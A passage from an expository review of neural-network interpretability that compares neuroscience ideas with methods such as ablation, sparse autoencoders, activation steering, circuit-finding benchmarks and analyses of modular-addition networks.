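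How much a single unit appears to matter depends on whether accuracy is measured overall or for each class. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed a unit that responded to beds from a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the average by 0.06 points, so it is easy to miss in an overall score.

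For more than half the units in the same layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, and removing more selective units tended to cause larger losses. With 365 classes, a unit's largest loss could be big by chance, but in the examples that Zhou and colleagues show, the damaged classes matched what the unit detected. They also confirmed that a unit's selectivity does not predict how much removing it lowers overall accuracy. The total size of its weights was a better predictor.

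Ablation can test only whether a trained network uses its selective units, not whether it could have learned the task without them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore added the average selectivity of the units to the training objective, with a coefficient that could reward or penalise it. In one network, penalising selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2%. In another, they cut selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without losing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a 2% change in accuracy. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network. A search for selective combinations of units also found less selectivity in the penalised networks, so the penalty had not just moved it from single units to combinations.

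Leavitt and Morcos noted that neuroscientists had already begun to doubt whether populations need selective neurons to represent things accurately. In a companion essay, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), they traced the habit of explaining networks by selective units to neuroscience, citing Barlow among others. They called class selectivity a possible red herring and urged researchers to study properties that exist across units.

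Their training experiments show that a network can work without much class selectivity. But a network that has selective units may still use them, as the bed unit shows. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that such units matter for learning in the first passes through the training data. Class selectivity is also only one kind of selectivity. A curve detector scores low on the index because it responds to many classes of object, but it may still be important and easy to interpret.

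### Compensation after ablation

Removing a component from a language model can have little effect because later components compensate, which makes the component look unimportant. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements, such as which sport a player played. For each layer, they measured how much its output directly raised the score of the model's preferred next word. They then replaced that output with the layer's output on a different prompt and measured how far the score fell.

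Ablating a layer should lower the preferred word's score by at least the layer's direct contribution, since later layers also lose an input they may need. For most layers, the score fell by less. When the researchers ablated the attention step in layer 18, for example, the one in layer 20 contributed more. Some late MLP steps that normally lower the preferred word's score also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two changes together made up for about 70% of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports compensation in several families of model, though it was incomplete and varied widely from prompt to prompt, sometimes overshooting.

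Newsome's monkeys had days to adapt to a lesion, but a language model can compensate for a removed component within a single computation, while its weights stay fixed, so the compensating mechanism must already be present. Suppose a later component's contribution to the right answer rises by 7 when an earlier component is removed. The later component may be a backup that switches on when the earlier one fails, or a counterweight that normally subtracts in proportion to the earlier one's output and stops when that output is gone. Full removal can't distinguish these explanations, but halving the earlier component's signal can. A counterweight's contribution should then rise by 3.5, while a backup might not respond at all.

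Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, ran a test of this kind on four language models that judged whether statements were true. In each model they found one or two MLP units that carried about half of the effect on the verdict. They moved these units in steps from their normal value ($\lambda = 1$) to their value for the opposite statement ($\lambda = -1$), and measured the contribution $E_r$ of each later component $r$. It followed a straight line,

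$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda,$$

with a slope reliably different from zero in 68 of 81 cases. In 52 of those the slope was negative, which makes the component a counterweight. Lines fitted at three settings also predicted the settings in between fairly well.

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is a counterbalancing effect that is part of the network's normal operation. Their conclusion is persuasive for this task, but they chose candidate units because those units write words related to truth or falsity, and the linear relationship held only within the units' normal range, so real backups may exist elsewhere.

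Removing components one at a time is a poor way to find those that compensate for the loss of others. Earlier researchers had documented eight backup attention heads in the small language model GPT-2 (heads are the parts of an attention step that work in parallel). *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to rediscover them. Ranking heads by the damage from removing each one alone scored 0.60, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking them by how much their importance grew after the three main heads were removed scored 0.94.

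### From units to directions

Polysemantic units make sense if a network represents more properties than it has units. Elhage, Hume and colleagues called this superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Suppose a layer of two units has to represent three properties, and gives them directions 120 degrees apart:

$$(1, 0), \qquad \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

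If only the first property is present, the layer's state is (1, 0). Its projections onto the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0, so the next layer recovers the properties correctly. If the first two properties are present, the projections are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the next layer recovers both at half strength. The scheme therefore works well when properties rarely occur together. Someone who recorded the first unit would find that it responds to all three properties, even though each has its own direction.

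A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions without anyone saying in advance what they stand for:

1. Record a layer's activity $x$ on a large amount of text.
2. Compute a much longer list of feature activations, $f = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\right)$.
3. Rebuild the activity as $\hat x = W_{\text{dec}}f + b$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction, and $f$ gives the amount of each.
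4. Adjust the weights to reduce $|x - \hat x|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$, keeping the columns at a fixed length. The first term rewards accurate rebuilding, and the second pushes most features to zero.
5. Read the passages that activate a feature most and give it a label. Then raise or lower the feature and see whether the model's output changes as the label suggests.

Researchers at Anthropic applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), the archival version of the study, compares 100 random features with 100 random MLP units. The features were significantly easier to interpret on average. Features also had almost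 nothing in common with even their best-matching units. However, about 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never became active.

A dictionary like this combines the two traditions in neuroscience. Each feature draws on many units, as in population-level description, but researchers then look for one meaning per feature, as they did with single neurons. The dictionary fits Barlow's dogmas fairly well, because few features are active at a time and each is about as complex as the meaning of a word. In 1996 Olshausen and Field had already connected sparse dictionaries to neuroscience by training one on natural images and obtaining features like Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells.

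The hybrid also shares some of the problems of tuning curves. A label based on the examples that activate a feature most strongly can miss what the feature does in the computation. The dictionary can obscure even a simple property. A feature that seems to mean "begins with S" may not activate on the word "short" because a separate feature for that word already represents its first letter.

### How well the dictionaries perform

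Several groups tested sparse autoencoders on practical tasks in 2025, with disappointing results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared them with simpler classifiers on 113 datasets and found no consistent advantage, even when examples were scarce or mislabelled. Wu, Arora and colleagues found that prompting a model steered it better than any method that changed its internal activity. They also found that sparse autoencoders detected concepts less well than a method that subtracts the average activity without the concept from the average activity with it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority after they did worse than ordinary linear classifiers at spotting unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests.

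These comparisons favour classifiers, because they learn from labelled examples and dictionaries do not. Another kind of test gives results that are harder to explain away. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze parts of the autoencoder at random values and trained only the rest. The frozen versions scored only 3 to 8% below the fully trained ones at detecting a property from five features. A version whose directions could move only a little from their random start rebuilt the activity about as well as a fully trained one.

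The usual tests may also be too easy to pass. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes scrambling a dictionary so that each feature had the wrong direction. The dictionary's score stayed practically the same on three of six standard benchmarks, because those three depend only on when features are active, not on their directions. The other three detected the fault.

The Golden Gate feature is still real in the sense that changing it changed the model's output. But a high score is weak evidence that a dictionary has found the variables the network uses. Dictionaries have been more convincing as a way to notice things nobody had thought to look for.

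### Straight and curved descriptions of the population

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou and colleagues (2023) cite a distinction from neuroscience between a Sherringtonian view, which explains cognition by the connections between neurons, and a Hopfieldian view, which explains it by movement through a population's state space. They classify mechanistic interpretability as Sherringtonian and their own approach as Hopfieldian.

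To study honesty, researchers give a model pairs of prompts that differ in whether they ask for honest answers, subtract one pattern of activity from the other, and take the first principal component of the differences. Projecting new activity onto this direction measures honesty, and adding a multiple of the direction to the activity makes the model more or less honest. Researchers can do this without knowing what any unit does, but they don't learn how the network computes the quantity they are measuring.

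Adding one fixed direction works best if the states lie along a straight line. If they instead lie on a circle of radius 1, and we move a state by 120 degrees along a straight path, the midpoint of that path is 0.5 from the centre. The network's activity may never normally go there.

Language models can behave oddly when steering moves their activity off the curved path it normally takes. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a model's predictions followed a bell curve, and the researchers steered its mean from 300 towards 700 by moving the activity in a straight line. By the time the mean reached 500, the predictions had spread out far too widely. The spread stayed about right when the researchers followed the curved path instead. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes a similar fault in which straight steering made the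 output jump to the far end, while curved steering moved it through the positions in order. *Curveball Steering* (2026) found that its nonlinear method helped most where the curvature was high.

The most detailed study of a curved representation is Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published in 2025). It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when to start a new line in text of fixed width. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it must compute how many characters the line already contains. In one example, the line is 42 characters long and the limit is 50. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model has to break the line.

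The researchers averaged the activity in an early layer at each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance among these averages, though not 95% of all the variance in the layer. In those six dimensions, the averages formed a twisting curve. Ten features from a sparse dictionary covered the curve. Each was active over its own range of counts, like a place cell along a track, and the ranges were wider at larger counts.

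A straight-line fit would have concealed all this, because it predicted the count from the activity with an $R^2$ of 0.985 even though the counts don't lie on a line. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a curve is useful because it keeps neighbouring counts distinct while using only six dimensions. On a straight line, 150 positions would be either too close together to tell apart or spread over an enormous range of values. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions.

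The model then uses the curve in three steps:

1. It represents the width of earlier lines on a second curve. An attention head rotates the two curves relative to each other, so that they match when the current count is slightly below the width.
2. Other heads do the same with different offsets. No single head can tell every distance from the edge apart, but the sum of their outputs can.
3. Near the end of the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie along roughly perpendicular directions. A flat boundary then separates the words that fit from those that don't.

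Interventions support this account. Erasing the six-dimensional space harmed line-break prediction much more than other predictions. Replacing the activity for a count of 42 characters with the average activity for another count changed whether the model broke the line.

The features and the curve describe the same thing, and the researchers needed both. They first looked for the mechanism without the feature dictionary and made little progress, partly because they were testing for quantities that the model did not represent cleanly. The features helped them find where to look. But describing the mechanism feature by feature broke it into many small interactions, which they call a complexity tax, and describing it as the rotation of a curve was much simpler. The geometric approach is hard to extend to concepts that have no numerical scale.

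T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the setup on openly available models and again found features tuned to positions in the line. The automatically generated labels for those features often did not describe their role in counting.

### A return to units

While these methods developed, many researchers assumed that single units were too muddled to use. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons were wrong to measure the output of an MLP step, which has no privileged basis because the step's weights have already mixed the units together. When they measured the units immediately after the activation function, they found circuits about 100 times smaller.

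Using a better method for estimating each unit's influence, researchers found that about 200 of the roughly 460,000 units in Llama 3.1 8B were enough to match verbs to their subjects almost as well as the whole model. Ablating those 200 and keeping the rest almost eliminated the ability. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller for the same performance.

They also asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Of 257 influential units, they picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups, such as one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Adjusting one unit from the capital group changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

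This is compatible with the finding that random units are harder to interpret than random features, because a few hundred units chosen for their influence on one task may be easy to interpret on that task and still respond to unrelated things elsewhere. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many units for a person to understand easily. But their result means that anyone proposing a new dictionary should check that it works better than the units themselves.

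Another option is to train networks whose units are easier to interpret. A unit with few connections cannot easily take part in many unrelated computations. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. On 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

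One circuit of nine connections closes a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first layer, one unit detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

A second circuit detects whether a list sits inside another list and so needs two closing brackets. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and checks whether the average is high enough. From this explanation, Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model leave out the second bracket. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a specific error is the kind of evidence that distinguished the two adders.

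*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that even single weights in such models can have a clear role, far more often than in ordinary models. Sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, however, and Gao and colleagues could not scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. They doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable models. They have begun training sparse models to imitate parts of ordinary ones, but the results are preliminary.

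### When units and directions disagree

Whether single units describe a network well can depend on a detail as small as its activation function. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained recurrent networks on 11 tasks and looked for a double dissociation between two of them, in which silencing one part of the network impairs only the first task and silencing another part impairs only the second. The first task was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the second was to report the stronger of two stimuli. They scored how separate the two tasks were, with zero meaning no separation.

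| What they silenced | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Units, grouped by their tuning | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Perpendicular sets of directions | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Sets of directions at any angle | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, the two tasks are partly separable by direction, but an investigator who lesioned units would conclude that the tasks share all their machinery. Even a computer search for the best way to divide up the units scored only 0.08. The contrast between the tanh and softplus networks fits Whittington and Dorrell's argument that non-negative firing rates keep a code aligned with single neurons, since a softplus unit's output never falls below zero, while a tanh unit's can.

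Saha and colleagues also found separate directions for grammar and meaning in language models, although the same units take part in both. For these models, however, they judged the separation by whether one set of directions picked out sentences with similar grammar and the other picked out sentences with similar meaning. That test does not show whether a model's processing of grammar could be impaired without impairing its processing of meaning.

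## Interpretability methods tested on networks whose workings are known

Jonas and Kording judged for themselves whether their analyses had explained the microprocessor. Interpretability researchers can run a stricter version of that experiment by building a network that carries out a known algorithm, applying a method to the network without using knowledge of the algorithm, and scoring the result against the algorithm.

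### Building a network around a program

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) wrote *Tracr*, a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer. The programming language has two kinds of instruction. One changes the value at each position in a text separately, which an MLP can do. The other gathers values from several positions, which attention can do.

The main example is a network that computes, at every position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For "xacx" the fractions are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. An MLP step marks each x with 1 and every other letter with 0, and an attention head then averages the marks up to the current position. The residual stream has 14 coordinates, of which twelve hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the fraction. Because the contents of each coordinate are known, anyone can check whether an interpretability method has found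 the right variables.

Compiled networks are too tidy to be a fair test. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, point out that most of their weights are zero and that they contain no superposition. They therefore trained more realistic networks to match the compiled ones internally, penalising three kinds of mistake:

1. The network gives the wrong output.
2. The network responds wrongly to a transplant. The researchers replace a variable in the compiled network with its value from another text, and do the same to the matching component of the new network. If they replace the marks for "xacx" with those for "aaaa", both networks should output only zeros.
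3. A component that matches no variable affects the output.

Without the third penalty, the spare components performed part of the computation. Adding it ensured that the researchers knew which components mattered, and the weights still looked much like those of an ordinary network.

Their collection has 86 networks, and adding to it is hard. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* describes a 2026 attempt to add networks for 30 more programs, of which only eight were usable. In 21 cases, the trained network failed to reproduce its program. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) instead starts from weights that implement a known algorithm and keeps the network close to them as it learns.

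### How circuit-finding methods scored

Gupta and colleagues tested five methods on 16 of their networks. One, ACDC, works backwards from the output, replacing each connection's signal with activity from another input and dropping the connection if this makes little difference. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all the connections at once from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. Subnetwork probing learns which components to keep.

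Each method was scored by the chance that it ranked a true connection above a false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than one from subnetwork probing 74% of the time and higher than one from attribution patching 91% of the time. An earlier comparison, using circuits that people had found by hand, showed no clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing. Part of ACDC's lead may be an artefact, because the test networks had unusually small gradients. A version of attribution patching that averages gradients over several steps did about as well as ACDC.

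Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared methods on both a known circuit and ordinary language models. One task was to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Nobody has an answer key for an ordinary model, so they measured faithfulness,

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is how strongly the output favours the right name. $N$ is the whole model, $C$ is the model with everything outside the circuit disabled, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything disabled. They then averaged the gap between $f$ and 1 over circuits of many sizes.

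| Method | Known circuit (1 is best) | Gap on GPT-2 (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patching each connection separately | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching, averaged over steps | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Similarity of signals, without intervention | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Patching each connection separately, which measures its effect exactly, had the smallest gap on GPT-2 but did worse than guessing on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they gave it too few examples, because it is slow, and that testing connections one at a time misses how they combine. The two columns come from different networks, and the known circuit is only one small case, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a later competition on the same benchmark,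 reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions both helped.

Faithfulness and correctness can also diverge within a single network. *CircuitKIT* (2026) ran six methods on GPT-2 for the task with Mary and John. One found a circuit that preserved the behaviour perfectly when the rest of the network was silenced, but it contained none of the 15 attention heads in the reference circuit. Another found two-thirds of those heads but scored only 0.22 for faithfulness. The reference circuit is imperfect, because people worked it out by hand. Gupta and colleagues found that some components outside the published circuit affect GPT-2's output more than some inside it.

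A circuit known to be correct can fail a faithfulness test. Gupta and colleagues took their network trained to compute the fraction of x's in its input and replaced the activity of every component outside the true circuit with that component's average. None of the network's answers then came within 0.05 of the right value, though 84% came within 0.25. Replacing the outside components one at a time had little or no effect. Replacing them all at once probably puts the network into states it never normally enters.

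### Explaining a circuit after finding it

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) told AI agents which components made up each of 84 known circuits and asked what the components did. The agents observed each component, proposed a role for it, and wrote code to test the proposal by intervening. The researchers left out the task with Mary and John because the agents might have remembered the published answer.

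The best agent correctly identified which of five general roles a component played for 79% of the components. Always choosing the most common role would have scored 44%. The highest score for identifying a whole circuit's task was 83%. Detailed descriptions were less accurate, scoring at most 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 means partly correct. The circuits averaged only two components each.

The stronger agents usually started with sensible hypotheses but often failed to test them properly. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, yet only 52% of its attempts to run code worked. Such failures should become rarer as models get better at programming.

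A correct description may still not help anyone. Barez and colleagues propose giving explanations to people and measuring whether they can predict the model's behaviour on new inputs, find the causes of its errors and suggest fixes that work.

When a model's workings are unknown, a method's poor score is hard to interpret because the proposed algorithm may be wrong. Mueller and colleagues tested whether language models carry the one when they add. If a model does, replacing the carry in 17 + 25 with the carry from 30 + 47 should change its answer from 42 to 32. When they used a method trained to find the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, the replacement produced the expected answer at most 65% of the time. The method may have missed part of the carry, or the model may add in some other way. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than single units in these tests.

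### Modular addition

The small transformer that adds by combining angles learned its algorithm during training. Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out the algorithm from the trained weights in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), and the network was small enough for them to check their account closely.

A single unit's activation rises and falls in a wave as one input number increases. The wave shows that the unit tracks the number's position in some cycle, but not what the network does with that position. The algorithm becomes visible when a cosine wave and a sine wave serve as the coordinates of a point on a circle.

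On a 12-hour clock, the number $a$ sits at an angle of $30a$ degrees. To add 8 and 6, start at 240 degrees and rotate by 180. The result is 420 degrees, which is the same as 60, so the answer is 2. The network gives each possible answer $c$ the score

$$\sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{p}(a + b - c)\right),$$

where $p$ is the number at which counting starts again and each $k$ is a frequency, the number of turns a point makes as its number goes from 0 to $p$. The score is highest when $c$ is the right answer.

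Using several frequencies widens the gap between the right answer's score and the others. With $p = 12$ and only $k = 1$, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.87, so a little noise could change the result. With $k = 1$ and $k = 5$ together, the right answer scores 2 and no wrong answer scores more than 1.

Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on four more networks trained from different random starts. Each relied on three or four main frequencies. A single cosine or sine of $a + b$ accounted for nearly all the variance in the activity expected to follow it.

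A similar network for multiplication seemed impossible to interpret until researchers reordered the numbers. Earlier work had found that it used nearly every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this result came from analysing multiplication with waves suited to addition. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then repeat, so every number from 1 to 6 has an exponent. Multiplying 2 by 6 therefore means adding their exponents, 2 and 3, to get $3^5$, which is 5. When researchers arrange the numbers by exponent, they find that the network uses few frequencies and that its units fall into clear groups. A tuning curve plotted in numerical order would have hidden this structure.

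### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that networks very similar to Nanda's often add using a different algorithm. They called this algorithm the Pizza and the rotation method the Clock.

The Pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle instead of rotating one by the other. On the 12-hour clock, 8 and 6 sit at 240 and 180 degrees, so their average lies at 210 degrees. The average of 0 and 2 lies directly opposite, at 30 degrees. Both pairs add up to 2 on the clock, and the average of every pair with that sum lies on the same line through the centre, like a cut across a pizza. The network therefore only has to identify which line the average is on to find the sum.

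This fails when the two numbers are half a circle apart. The pairs 1 + 7 and 4 + 10 both average to the centre, although their sums are 8 and 2. Other frequencies have to supply the missing information. A Clock does not have this problem, so the algorithms differ in which sums are hard to compute, as the two adders did when damaged.

When Zhong and colleagues varied the networks' width and attention strength, the networks switched sharply between the two algorithms. Many ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm at once. A full explanation of one network could therefore be wrong for another trained on the same task with nearly the same design.

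Later papers argue that the difference is smaller than it looks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both as rough versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after several divisions. In one Pizza network that adds modulo 59, a group of units with frequency 15 responds to roughly every fourth number, because 59/15 is about 3.9. Each group narrows the answer to a set of spaced-out candidates, and combining the groups leaves only one. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) attributes the differences between networks to how the waves for the two inputs line up in the first layer, and finds that the networks' outputs tend to share a shape.

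The shared description explains why both kinds of network can add, but predicting which sums will be hard for a network still requires knowing which kind it is. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) presents a method for estimating whether the same explanation applies to two networks without first finding that explanation.

### Random networks with interpretable features

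Researchers can also test a method on a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models (70 million to 7 billion parameters) and on copies with random weights. As a control, they fed trained models fresh noise in place of each token.

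A language model wrote a description of each feature, then judged which marked tokens in passages fitted the description. In the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. The noise control scored close to chance.

A random network can still preserve information about which token it received, and a feature that responds to one word is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas those in trained networks became less so in later layers. The high scores were therefore correct, but they did not show that the features reflected anything the network had learned.

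In some settings, trained and random networks do give different results. Earlier researchers found that these scores distinguished trained one-layer models from random ones, and Heap and colleagues saw a wider gap in their smaller models than in their larger ones. In chess-playing transformers, sparse autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

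### Interventions that point to the wrong place

*Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter on what neuroscience and machine learning have borrowed from each other, argues that interventions can mislead researchers in both fields. For example, an intervention can create a localization illusion, in which researchers attribute a function to the wrong part of a network.

For example, suppose a feature is either −1 or 1 and the network carries it to the output through a variable $w$. In the layer being studied, $u$ also follows the feature but has no effect on the output, while $v$ can affect the output but is normally 0. The output is $w + 2v$. An investigator takes an input with the feature at −1, so that $(u, v) = (-1, 0)$, and patches in activity from an input where $(u, v) = (1, 0)$, but only along the direction halfway between $u$ and $v$. The state becomes $(0, 1)$, and the output changes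 from −1 to 1, as if the layer had held the feature in that direction, but the change happens because the patch activated $v$, a pathway the network normally never uses.

Makelov and colleagues (2023) raised the problem of dormant pathways. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues (2024) replied that an explanation found in this way still lets people predict and control the model. That is a reasonable defence if control is the goal, but it does not show that the network normally computes the feature there.

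Locating a fact in a network does not reliably indicate where to edit the network to change that fact, according to research by Hase and colleagues that Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) cite in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*. Researchers had traced the recall of facts in GPT models to MLP steps in the middle layers, which suggested editing facts there. The Transmitter reports that changing weights outside the located part can also produce the desired output. Similarly, an engineer could make an adder give 9 for 7 + 1 by rewiring its output, without touching the carries. Vilas and colleagues think the mistake was to assign the MLP steps a role before working out, step by step, how the model recalls a fact.

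Simplified models can also mislead, because a model that fits the training data may fail on new data. Suppose a layer's output is $h_1 + h_2$, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are independent. If $h_1$ has a variance of 9 on the training data and $h_2$ has a variance of 0.01, a simplified model that keeps only $h_1$ explains 99.9% of the output's variance. On new data where both have a variance of 9, it explains half.

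### More than one explanation, and too many to search

A method may also find only one of several correct explanations. Méloux and colleagues found that widening the hidden layers of small logic networks from two units to five raised the median number of interpreted circuits from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one interpreted circuit. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the final layers alone.

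Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one. One suggested remedy is a stricter requirement that an explanation account for all of a network's activity and give a causal justification for anything it leaves out. The third penalty in InterpBench enforces part of this requirement. But several interpretations may still fit the components inside a known circuit, so a benchmark that accepts only one answer could mark a valid alternative as wrong.

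*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that each network has one true explanation, the one that matches its internal steps as well as its outputs. But in the XOR network, two different algorithms matched the internal steps equally well. Anyone who holds that the true explanation is unique therefore needs another test to identify it.

Searching for explanations is also hard in principle, since Adolfi and colleagues proved that many versions of the circuit-finding problem are intractable in the worst case. According to The Transmitter, this means that the number of experimental interventions needed can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and that settling for an approximate answer does not remove the problem. The small version of GPT-2, for example, has 144 attention heads. Silencing every pair takes 10,296 trials, but silencing every possible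 subset would take about $2 \times 10^{43}$.

A worst-case proof shows that any efficient method fails on some networks, but it does not show that trained networks are among them. An extreme case would be a network whose behaviour changed only when one particular set of 70 heads was silenced. There is no obvious reason for ordinary training to produce such a network, although networks with backup components are a mild version of it. Researchers can also look for patterns in the weights. Nanda and colleagues found the rotations by noticing that the weights used only a few frequencies, without trying every subset of units.

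*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* conjectures that people can understand the algorithms of any network that generalises. Such a network must have captured some regularity in its data, which should allow a description shorter than a list of its answers. The modular addition networks fit the conjecture, but a short description might still rely on concepts that nobody has thought of. The conjecture also gives little assurance that people could understand a network deliberately built to be hard to analyse.

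The Transmitter concludes that these results should worry neuroscientists as much as interpretability researchers. The worst-case argument may well be more serious for brains, where experimenters can read fewer connections and run fewer interventions.

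## Which level explains: mechanism, dynamics and representation

Researchers could have a correct wiring diagram of a network and a correct equation for how its population state changes, and still disagree about which explains what the network does. Philosophers and neuroscientists have long had this argument about brains, and some now apply the same positions to artificial networks.

### Connections or states

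Representation engineering follows the Hopfieldian view, one of two views of cognition that David Barack and John Krakauer (2021) distinguished. The other, the Sherringtonian view, explains cognition the way the physiologist Charles Sherrington explained reflexes, in terms of specific neurons, what each does to its inputs, and how they connect. The Hopfieldian view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, explains cognition in terms of movement within a population's state space or transformations between such spaces.

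Sherringtonians and Hopfieldians disagree about the order of explanation. Barack and Krakauer deny that this is just the neuron doctrine against the population doctrine. A Sherringtonian can accept that neurons work in groups if their connections explain what the group does, and a Hopfieldian can accept that grid cells exist if the population explains their firing. When a ball breaks a window, the ball's speed explains the break, and the throw explains the speed. Similarly, a Hopfieldian holds that population states explain cognition, while the wiring explains only the states.

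Barack and Krakauer favour the Hopfieldian view, partly because of how thoughts carry meaning. If only single neurons can stand for things, the brain needs either one neuron for "snow is white" or separate neurons for "snow", "white" and "is", in which case nothing represents the whole thought. This is a good objection to a strict Sherringtonian, but they had already allowed Sherringtonians to use population codes, which don't require single neurons to carry all the meaning.

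Barack and Krakauer also argue that the Hopfieldian view covers more systems, because anyone can redescribe a circuit as movement through a state space, but not every such movement has a neuron-by-neuron description. But a description that fits every circuit explains little by itself. For example, the 6502 microprocessor moves through a state space with 3,510 axes, one per transistor, and knowing this doesn't help locate its adder. Barack and Krakauer accept that their view still needs a theory of which operations these movements carry out.

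Single-cell details may also matter more than Hopfieldians expect. *Cellular computation and cognition* argues that individual neurons contribute far more to computation and memory than the units of standard network models do. Barack and Krakauer themselves cite evidence that single neurons in the human cortex can compute exclusive-or, the problem neuroscientists often use to show why populations need mixed selectivity.

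### The mechanists' requirement

David Kaplan and Carl Craver set a stricter condition in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011). They hold that a model explains a phenomenon only if its variables correspond to parts, activities or properties of the mechanism that produces it, and if the relations between the variables correspond to causal relations between the parts. On their view, a model without this mapping may describe and predict a phenomenon but does not explain it, just as a falling barometer predicts a storm without explaining it.

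One of their main examples is the Haken–Kelso–Bunz model of finger movements. People can wag their index fingers in alternation at a slow pace, but as they speed up, the fingers suddenly switch to moving in and out together. If $\phi$ is the difference between the two fingers' positions in the cycle, the model is

$$\frac{d\phi}{dt} = -a\sin\phi - 2b\sin 2\phi.$$

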